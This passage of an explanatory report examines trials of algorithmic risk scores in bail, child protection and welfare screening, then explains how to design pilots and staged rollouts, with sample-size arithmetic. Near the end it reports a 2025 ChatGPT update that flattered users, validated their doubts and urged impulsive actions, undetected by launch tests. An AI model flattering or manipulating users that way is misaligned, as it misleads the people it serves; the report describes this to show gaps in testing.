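This is stronger evidence than Wisconsin's, because students were randomly assigned to the programme and the trial lasted long enough to measure graduation itself. But the trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed, or whether the same advisers would have done as well by contacting every student.

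### Bail decisions in Dane County

Researchers tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in live bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. It rates an arrested person's risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit to be released.

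*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the next number, so they could not steer cases into either group. The same judge decided both kinds of case, so differences between judges cannot explain the results.

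Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the breakdown:

| Judge's decision | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
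| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score, so the score mainly changed which defendants were given cash bail rather than how many.

To judge whether these changes were improvements, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, researchers can identify only the first kind from the records.

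Random assignment offers a way round the problem. The share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. That share has two parts:

P(no new crime on a signature bond) = P(signature bond and no new crime) + P(unnecessary cash bail).

If the total is the same in both groups, any rise in the first part means an equal fall in unnecessary cash bail. In the data Imai and colleagues published, the judge gave a signature bond to someone who then committed no new crime in 494 of 943 cases without the score (52.4%) and in 503 of 948 with it (53.1%). Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. With slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in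 either kind of mistake or in the overall error rate.

The researchers concluded that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, with no clear reduction in missed crimes. The trial had no group in which the tool decided, so they based this on the best and worst results consistent with the data. When they gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open large language model, it was also harsher than the judge. That result is weak evidence about newer models, but any model given only those inputs would also lack the police account of the arrest and what lawyers sometimes told the judge about the person's job and family.

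This seems to conflict with the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a model could do much better than judges. But they used the model to rank defendants and held the release rate fixed. Dane County's tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. Some of the tool's extra mistakes therefore come from a severe cut-off, which a court could change without changing the scores. Whether the tool's severity is a fault also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The evidence clearly favoured the judge only if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. It did not clearly favour the tool at any weighting tested.

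The trial measured whether the judge identified risky people, not whether bail improved outcomes. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, imposing it counts as a correct decision even though it prevents nothing. The judge may also have applied habits learned from the scores to cases without them, which would shrink the measured effect. The 2025 paper uses interim data from about 40% of the enrolled cases and presents the results as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final analysis.

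### Child protection in Colorado

Two trials in child protection had more encouraging results. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. In a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) randomized which households' risk scores the teams could see. A household that was reported again stayed in the same group. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

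The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years, a proxy for serious harm. It summarised past records that staff could already look up and left out the new allegation. The AUC was 0.76. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with statewide hospital records, which are a more independent test than the child-protection agency's own files because the agency does not produce them. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the score had no effect). Injury admissions were 21% lower for these children, with an average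 of 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 (p = 0.068).

These results are promising but statistically fragile. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but not the index that combines them, and a simpler count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). Two other results support the finding. All six kinds of visit became less common, and the 11% of children in the score group whose score was temporarily unavailable when staff tried to see it fared no better than the children in the control group.

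Surprisingly, teams that could see the score did not investigate more families or investigate high-scoring children more often, but they did seem to choose better. Among children whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had the score, which suggests that teams got better at recognising children who were safe. Among the children they did investigate, investigators discovered injuries in about 11% when the team had the score, compared with about 6% when it did not.

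Grimon and Mills think the teams were weighing the benefit of a visit as well as the child's risk. The agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, and another visit to the same family might add little. The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The gains were also concentrated in reports that the notes described as uncertain or that took a long time to discuss. The score may have saved staff from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed. The trial cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded staff to think about the family's past.

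The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule did not clearly perform better than staff who could see the score. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families.

### Child protection in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score changed decisions as expected, in that children with the highest predicted risk more often entered foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment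 also fell.

Fewer reports are weaker evidence of safety than fewer injuries. A report depends on whether a teacher, doctor or neighbour notices something and decides to call, and a child who has moved into foster care may attract fewer reports for that reason alone. Allegheny County, around Pittsburgh, at first predicted both repeat reports and removals, but later stopped predicting repeat reports. The county's Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that a child could score high for repeat reports without being at risk of serious abuse or neglect. In Colorado, the score had no detectable effect on repeat reports even though hospital visits fell, so the two measures can give different results.

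Foster care is also a far more drastic step than an investigation. Baron and colleagues show that the score led to more placements for the children rated most at risk. A count of later reports cannot show whether those children were better off in foster care.

### What the trials show about race

Neither child-protection trial supports a confident claim about race. The Colorado trial included only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. This gap almost disappeared when teams could see the score, but some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points when teams could see the score, but this estimate is very uncertain.

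Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score cut racial, ethnic, sex and income gaps in harm by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result from a joint test of the gaps, which the researchers have since traced to a problem in how their software ran the test.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in Northampton County, but a trial can miss a real increase if it includes too few children from a minority group. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences in bail decisions. They found tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, although the tool does not use sex as an input. A score can therefore affect groups differently because of how a person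 responds to it, and an audit of the scores alone would not find this.

### What separates the tools that helped

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider evidence on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole. They separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. A tool that predicts well may not predict better than a judge, and one that does may still not improve the judge's decisions. In one set of cited studies, six bail tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which is better than chance (0.5). Comparisons with judges give mixed results. Judges know things that the data leave out, such as a defendant's remorse, but irrelevant details and tiredness can also sway them.

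Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on judges' bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the recommendations, and there is little evidence on when this makes a decision better or worse. A judge who overrides the tool might be using information it lacks, or might be discarding good advice. In Dane County, the researchers found no sign that the judge was especially good at knowing when to override the tool.

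The tools that helped were not consistently more accurate than those that did not. Wisconsin's dropout model had an AUC of 0.80 and Colorado's child-protection model had one of 0.76, yet the evidence of benefit is better in Colorado. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models predict different events. What people can do in response to a prediction seems to matter more. Georgia State had advisers, and both child-protection agencies had staff with the power to step in, while Wisconsin gave schools warnings and left them to work out a response.

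Scores may also help more when the task is harder. In both Dane County and Colorado, the scores summarised information that staff could already obtain. A judge in Dane County can quickly take in nine factors about one person, while a child-protection team in Colorado has minutes to make sense of years of records about a whole household. A summary saves the team more work, and Colorado's gains came mostly from complicated reports. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the trials also differed in their outcomes and in the kind of advice given.

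How closely staff follow a score is a poor measure of the score's value. Trials in Northampton County and Colorado both reported benefits, although supervisors in Northampton County acted more often on high scores and teams in Colorado did not. An agency that tracked only how often staff agreed with the tool would have counted Dane County as a success and Colorado as a failure.

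## How is a pilot designed to give a clear answer?

The bail trial in Dane County and the child-protection trial in Colorado randomly assigned which cases came with a risk score, so researchers could attribute differences in outcomes to the score. If an agency instead turns on its software in a few offices and checks whether the figures improve, it can't separate the software's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime. To avoid this, the agency has to make several choices before the pilot starts.

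The UK government covers those choices in *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), a supplement to the Magenta Book, the Treasury's manual on evaluating public policy. It advises evaluators to consider an experiment first, and to rule it out only if it is infeasible or inappropriate. AI suits experiments well because an agency can control who has access to software, and when, more easily than it can for something like new infrastructure.

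### The question and the outcome

A pilot needs a more specific question than "Does the system work?" A benefits agency could ask whether showing caseworkers a risk score lowers the share of entitled claimants who lose at least a month's benefit within six months of applying. It should name this main outcome in advance so that it can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. If the agency measures 20 independent outcomes and the system affects none of them, it still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "statistically significant" difference.

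Often the agency mainly wants to know that the system does no harm. A pilot that finds no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small pilot will miss all but the largest effects. The agency should decide before the pilot how much worsening it would tolerate, say half a percentage point, and expand the system's use only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse.

### What to randomise

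The guidance lists three things a pilot can randomize: who has access to the system, when they get it, and who is encouraged to use it. Access can vary by case, staff member or office.

| What chance decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases get a score | Caseworkers see scores for half of their claims | They may apply what they learn from the scores to the other half |
| Which staff see scores | Half of the caseworkers have access | Colleagues share advice, and some are much stricter than others |
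| Which offices use the system | Half of the offices have access | The pilot needs many offices |
| When each office starts | Offices join month by month in random order | The analysis has to separate the system's effect from changes over time |
| Who gets encouragement | Everyone has access, but half get training | Most people may ignore the encouragement |

Randomising cases usually needs the fewest people. Randomising offices shows more of what would happen in normal use, because a whole office can reorganise its work around the system.

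Encouragement suits a tool that everyone already has, but it makes the tool's effect harder to detect. Suppose training raises the share of caseworkers who use a tool from 20% to 60%. Only 40% of them change what they do, so an effect of 1 percentage point appears as a difference of 0.4 points between the trained and untrained groups, and the pilot needs about six times as many cases to detect it.

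An agency can also run a pilot with fewer claims if it applies both processes to every claim and randomises only those where they disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, caseworkers and the model disagreed about only 60. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 claimants come to harm under the old process, including 24 of the disputed 60, and that the model would prevent harm to 10 of those 24. A pilot that randomised all claims would need about 13,500 to detect the improvement reliably. A pilot that randomised only disputed claims would need about 240 of them, which would take about 4,000 claims to produce. This design requires caseworkers to keep making their own selection for every claim without seeing the model's.

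### The comparison group

The comparison group normally continues with business as usual, and under the guidance, evaluators should document exactly what that involves before the system is introduced. This is hard for work that relies on judgement, such as deciding whether a claim looks suspicious.

The two groups must also not affect each other. If they share investigators, and the claims with scores take up most of the investigators' time, fewer claims in the other group get checked. The difference between the groups then exaggerates the system's effect. An agency can prevent this by reserving part of the investigators' time for each group. It should also hide from investigators how a claim was selected, because someone who knows that a computer flagged it may look harder for a mistake.

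Another difficulty in piloting large language models is that people in the control group may be able to use one too. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of AI assistance, mostly comparing a group that worked with a model to a group that worked without one. One recurring problem was how easily the control group could get access to a model. For example, a caseworker randomly assigned to work unaided may have a chatbot on their phone.

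Where random assignment isn't possible, the guidance suggests other comparisons. One is the regression discontinuity design that researchers used to study Wisconsin's dropout warnings. Another is difference-in-differences. If wrongful refusals fall from 6% to 4% in offices with the system and from 6% to 5% in offices without it, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 percentage point, because the rest of the fall would probably have happened without the system. This assumes that both sets of offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the agency chose its best-run offices for the pilot.

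### Starting offices in random order

An agency that plans to extend a system to every office can still test its effects with a stepped-wedge trial, in which all offices begin on the old process and switch at randomly assigned times.

| Offices | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
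| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The analysis has to compare offices within the same month. Suppose the system has no effect, but a recovering economy lowers the rate of some harm everywhere by half a percentage point a month, from 6% in month 1 to 4% in month 5. The ten "old" cells in the table then average 5.5% and the ten "new" cells average 4.5%. The averages differ because the "new" cells fall mostly in the later months, but an analyst who compared only the averages would conclude that the system had cut the rate by one percentage point.

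Statisticians therefore fit an equation such as

Y(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + θ × X(i, t) + error,

where Y(i, t) is the harm rate in office i in month t, a(i) allows for lasting differences between offices, and b(t) allows for whatever affects every office that month. X(i, t) is 1 if the office has switched and 0 if it has not, so θ is the effect of the system. In the example θ comes out as zero.

The design is politically convenient because no office misses out. But by month 5 no office is still using the old process, so an effect that takes a year to appear is hard to detect. The simple equation also assumes that the effect is the same in an office's first month as in its fourth, which is unlikely if staff are still learning. A timetable that brings in every office also makes it awkward to stop, and the pilot can inform the decision to go ahead only if the agency is willing to halt between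 steps.

### How many cases

Suppose 5% of claimants suffer some harm under the old process and the agency hopes to reduce this to 4%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of cases needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

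The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.04, this gives 7.85 × 0.0859 / 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases per arm. The difference between the rates is squared, so smaller effects require many more cases. Detecting a fall from 5% to 4.5% takes about 28,400 cases per arm.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but claims in one office share the same manager, local economy and habits. Statisticians describe this with the within-office correlation ρ, which is 0 if two claims from the same office are no more alike than two from different offices. If chance assigns whole offices with m cases each, the agency has to multiply the sample by

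1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 50 cases per office and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98 and the requirement rises to about 13,300 cases per arm, from roughly 270 offices. With 500 cases per office, the agency would still need about 150 offices per arm, and even with unlimited cases it would need 135. An agency with 20 offices can't detect this effect by comparing one half with the other. It has to randomise cases or staff, or use a design such as the stepped wedge that also compares each office with its own past.

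These numbers also limit what a pilot can show about fairness. If a minority makes up 10% of claimants, a pilot with 6,700 cases per arm includes only 670 minority claimants in each arm. To detect the same fall among them, the agency would need a pilot ten times as large.

Most existing trials of AI assistance are far smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 55 people in each arm, a trial can reliably detect a rise in the success rate on a task from 50% to 75%. That may be enough to show whether a chatbot helps people with a laboratory protocol, but it is too few people to reliably detect a harm that affects one claimant in twenty.

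Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that researchers have a duty to design field experiments carefully because the experiments directly affect the people in them. On this view, a pilot that is too small is hard to justify because it exposes people to an untested system and produces little evidence.

### Ruling out a rare harm

Some harms, such as a family being evicted after a mistaken suspension of benefit, are so serious that the agency needs to know they almost never happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agency that has seen no evictions in 1,000 cases can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, it must see about 30,000 cases without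 an eviction. If one eviction occurs among the 30,000, the upper limit rises to about 1 in 6,300.

The rule applies only if the agency would have noticed the harm. An office that learns of evictions only when someone complains can't assume that 30,000 cases without a complaint were all safe. The rule also doesn't show whether the system caused a harm, because some claimants lose their homes under any process. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000 compared with the old process, the pilot would need about 235,000 cases under each process. For harms this rare, it usually makes more sense to investigate whether the system contributed to each one.

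### Length and conditions for stopping

A pilot has to last as long as its outcome takes to appear. If an investigation takes four months and an appeal another two, a three-month pilot ends before most of its mistakes are found. The agency can stop adding cases after three months, but it should keep following the ones it has. A longer pilot also gives staff time to get used to the system, which matters because they may follow a new score at first and later ignore it, or the reverse.

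Before the launch, the agency should write down who can stop the pilot and on what evidence. For example, it might stop the pilot if the rate of wrongful suspensions in the group with scores exceeds the rate in the comparison group by 3 percentage points after 1,000 cases in each. Frequent checks raise the risk of stopping because of chance, so early checks need stricter limits. The agency should also decide in advance what happens if the result is unclear. Robodebt grew from a pilot into a national scheme. An agency can reduce the risk of repeating that by switching the system off when the pilot ends, unless someone makes the case for keeping it.

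### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam prepared for its pilot more thoroughly than most governments but still ended up without a comparison group. The city wanted software to replace caseworkers in the first screening of welfare applications, which picks out those that seem to need investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias and do better than its caseworkers.

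The model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations, so it could learn any prejudices that had shaped them, and the city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. If exactly half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but only 7% of real applications are, an application that scores 0.56 has about a 9% chance of being investigation-worthy.

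The city tested fairness by comparing the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that the burden of needless investigations should fall equally on all groups. With the original model, the share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. By another common measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, since 40% of the flags on them were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants.

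The city then tried the model on real applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seemed to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

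To correct the model, the city gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between nationality and suspicion. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a member of staff.

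The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the register gives April to July. The model screened every incoming application, and an employee checked each flag before a full investigation began. The bias now ran in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system.

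Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. That fits the mismatch between the training data and real applications, and a low cut-off would have been easy to fix. The reversed bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have gone too far, or the people who applied that summer may have differed from earlier applicants. Some of it may also have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%, and reliably detecting that gap would take about 3,200 applicants of each sex.

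A comparison group would have helped identify the cause, but the model had completely replaced the old screening, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model, with the same investigators checking both. If the caseworkers had also started to wrongly flag more women that summer, the cause would probably have been a change in the applicants. The city could also have run the original model on the same applications, without acting on its results, to see what the reweighting had changed.

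The pilot arguably succeeded. The city had stated its goals, saw that the system wasn't meeting them, and gave up a project that had taken years. The pilot affected few applicants compared with a permanent system. The city also gave journalists its code and documents when they asked, while Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its own model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

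The city's pilot worked as a safeguard but was a poor experiment. It can be criticised for exposing every applicant to the model when half would have been enough, and for putting some through needless investigations to discover that the cut-off was poorly set. A shadow test of the corrected model on current applications would have shown that it flagged too many people. The city also went back to relying on caseworkers whose own decisions had shown bias, without testing whether a model with a higher cut-off would have treated applicants better.

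Lighthouse Reports says its results largely agree with internal Amsterdam city reports that are not public. The city ran Lighthouse's tests itself because of privacy law. It could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, but the differences did not change the substance of the results. The city's register entry for the algorithm, last changed in September 2025, marks it as out of use but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot.

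### A live test in Universal Credit

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is now testing an AI model on a much larger benefit, Universal Credit, which supports working-age people on low incomes. In Targeted Case Reviews, staff check whether existing claims are correct. These reviews will reach millions of claimants in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the model is meant to help choose which claims to review. The department said that staff would make all decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants might be at a disadvantage.

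Parliament has obtained few figures on the department's use of such models. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion the department had upheld, and how the rates differed by characteristics protected in British law, such as sex, race and disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures but stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That does not rule out a model that selects claims for a review.

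Earlier answers also depended on wording. In April 2024 a minister said that "advanced analytics" found patterns suggesting fraud or error so that staff, including Targeted Case Review agents, could review the claims (*Social Security Benefits*, 2024, copied on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records). That December another minister said that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select cases for these reviews (*Universal Credit*, Parallel Parliament, 2024). Both statements could be true, but a claimant would struggle to tell from them whether software had picked out their claim.

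The department has published more about other work. It releases figures on the review programme as a whole in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information*. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) reports that in July 2025 DWP published a fairness assessment of an older model that flags risky requests for advance payments, then its only machine learning model in large-scale use. DWP told MPs that this model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The government also gave the size of a trial of a new way of deciding disability benefit claims, though ministers did not describe the new method as AI. Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records that the trial covered about 1% of assessments from March 2026 and 4% from June, or roughly 2,800 to 3,300 people a month in the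 second phase. An outsider can therefore calculate that the second phase would need nine to eleven months to reach the 30,000 cases required to rule out a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases.

A good test of the Universal Credit model would not need to be large. In 2024–25, staff found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, against an expected 24%, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. To test whether the model raises that share from 20% to 24%, the department would need about 1,700 reviews chosen with the model and 1,700 chosen in the existing way during the same months. Reviewing a further random sample of claims would show what both methods miss. Even if the model did clearly better, the test would not show how reviews affect people whose claims are correct, who were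 four in five of those reviewed in 2024–25.

The department's most senior civil servant told MPs that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to The Stack, a technology news site. That is a fair reason to keep the model's inputs private, but knowing the number of claims in a test, the comparison group or the error rates for men and women wouldn't help a fraudster. At the same hearing, another official promised that the annual accounts would include publishable analyses of bias, overseen by analysts who don't run the systems. *DWP's approach to innovation*, published by the National Audit Office in October 2026, found that the department pilots new ideas before scaling them but should apply good practice more consistently.

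### When the model changes during the trial

A standard trial assumes that everyone in the treatment group gets the same treatment. But a supplier may update its model at any time, and a pilot can then average over quite different systems. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 5% of claimants, while the model wrongly flags 4% for the first three months and, after an update, 6% for the next three. The model's six-month average is also 5%, so the agency concludes that the model makes no difference, although the first version was better than the caseworkers and the second was worse.

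The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed repeatedly raised the problem of an AI system changing during a trial. The change can be a new model, a different safety filter or a new configuration. One remedy in the study is to fix the exact version of the model for the whole trial, called using a versioned snapshot. For a decision system, the agency should also fix the cut-off, the data feeds and any written instructions to the model, and it may need a contract that stops the supplier from changing them.

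Freezing the model during a trial may produce a precise result about a model that nobody would still buy. One expert complained that people often confuse how well users perform with AI today and how well they would perform a few years after a launch, once they have had practice. A trial of a frozen model can measure only how well they perform today.

If an agency can't avoid an update, for example because the old version has a security flaw, it should switch every case in the treatment group to the new version on a recorded date, keep the comparison group running, and report the versions separately. Each version needs its own sample, so a pilot that required 6,700 cases per arm now requires 6,700 per arm for each version. An update is especially hard to handle in a stepped-wedge trial, because it affects only the offices already using the product, and the month term in the analysis, which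 is the same for all offices, can't adjust for it. Alternatively, the agency can define the treatment from the start as the product together with its updates. This measures what the agency would be buying, but the result applies to future use only if later updates are about as good as those in the trial.

After the trial, the agency can run the new version on the trial's cases and count how many decisions would differ. Suppose the trial found that the system reduced the share of people harmed from 5% to 4%. If the new version would change the decision for 0.2% of people, and staff respond to it as they did to the old one, the harm rate among similar people can't rise above 4.2%, which is still below 5%. If it would change 2% of decisions, the rate could reach 6%, higher than without the system. The agency would then need a new trial, though it could limit this to cases on which the two versions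 disagree.

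## How do companies test AI while rolling it out in stages?

Most companies keep changing a product while a pilot runs. LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year when Xu, Duan and Huang described its methods in *SQR* (2018). Such companies test a new version as they expand its use, in a staged rollout that starts with a small share of users and adds more if nothing goes wrong.

### From 1% to 50%

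Suppose an online lender gets 10,000 loan applications a day and has a new model for deciding which to approve. It could plan these stages:

| Share on the new model | Time | Applications affected | What the lender looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 200 | Crashes, missing data, absurd decisions |
| 5% | 3 days | 1,500 | A jump in complaints or abandoned applications |
| 20% | 1 week | 14,000 | Smaller changes for the worse, strain on staff |
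| 50% | 4 weeks | 140,000 | The effect on the result the lender most wants to improve |

To choose who goes first, the software can give each applicant a random number from 1 to 100. Applicants with the number 1 get the new model in the first stage, those with numbers 1 to 5 in the second, and so on.

The lender judges the model by a main metric, such as the share of applicants who take out a loan and make the first payment on time. It also watches guardrail metrics, such as the complaint rate, which the new model must not worsen. If one of these crosses a limit, an automatic rollback returns everyone to the old model.

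Firms differ in what they count as passing a guardrail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the rules at the streaming company Spotify. (An A/B test is the industry's name for a randomised trial.) A guardrail there passes only if the data rule out a worsening larger than a fixed margin. A separate deterioration test raises an alarm only if the data show that a metric has got worse. Suppose the lender would accept a rise in complaints of up to 0.2 percentage points, and its data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.4. The deterioration test raises no alarm because complaints may not have risen, but the guardrail fails because they may have risen by more than 0.2 points.

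Strict guardrails can block harmless products. If a harmless product has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five (0.8⁵). Each test therefore needs more statistical power, which usually means more users.

Spotify also checks the sizes of the groups. If the lender meant to split 100,000 applicants equally but its records show 51,000 and 49,000, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. The new application page may be crashing for some people before the software counts them, which would leave those with the worst experience out of the results.

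A firm can also overrule its guardrails. *AgentX* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges A/B tests of recommendation software. A change that severely worsens a guardrail metric is blocked, but one that worsens it moderately can go ahead after an exception review if the gain is large enough. This is reasonable when the same people gain and lose, but harder to defend if the guardrail protects loan applicants and the gain goes to the lender.

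### Catching malfunctions and measuring effects

Many rollouts are designed only to catch malfunctions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed language-model application, monitoring delays, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling back the change if results worsen. This method, called a canary release, is a good way to find broken software, but two days of error rates can't show whether the people affected are better off.

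A staged rollout can measure a new version's effects only if the company randomly chooses who gets it first and keeps the rest on the old version long enough for results to appear. If a lender gave a new model to its best-run branches first, it would notice a crash just as quickly, but it could not separate the model's effect on repayment from the effect of good management.

At LinkedIn, the small stages serve to limit damage and the 50% stage serves to measure effects, because equal groups give the most precise comparison. If a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

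1 / (q(1 − q)),

which is 101 when q is 1% and 4 when q is 50%. With a steady flow of new applicants, one day at 50% is therefore about as informative as 25 days at 1%. Xu and colleagues advise at least a week at 50%, since a one-day test gives too much weight to heavy users. LinkedIn sometimes also keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether an effect lasts.

Even a randomised test can miss a harm that nobody measures. In April 2025 OpenAI tried an update to ChatGPT on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test and launched. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the test measured things such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences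 and usage, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. The company completed the rollout on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April.

Rollback, which means restoring an earlier model, suits a chatbot better than a decision system. If a model wrongly rejects 200 loan applications, rollback doesn't help those applicants unless the lender reopens their applications.

### Rare and slow harms

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 applications, the new model approves a loan to a fraudster using someone else's name. There is a 98% chance that this won't happen in the first 200 applications. Even at the end of the 20% stage, after 15,700 applications, there is about a one-in-five chance that it hasn't happened yet. Once the model handles every application, it will happen about once a day.

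Staged rollouts can also miss harms that take longer to appear than the rollout lasts. The lender's plan puts everyone on the new model after 40 days, before any borrower has had time to miss three monthly payments. The lender could keep 5% of applicants on the old model for a year and compare defaults, but most of the harm would have been done by then.

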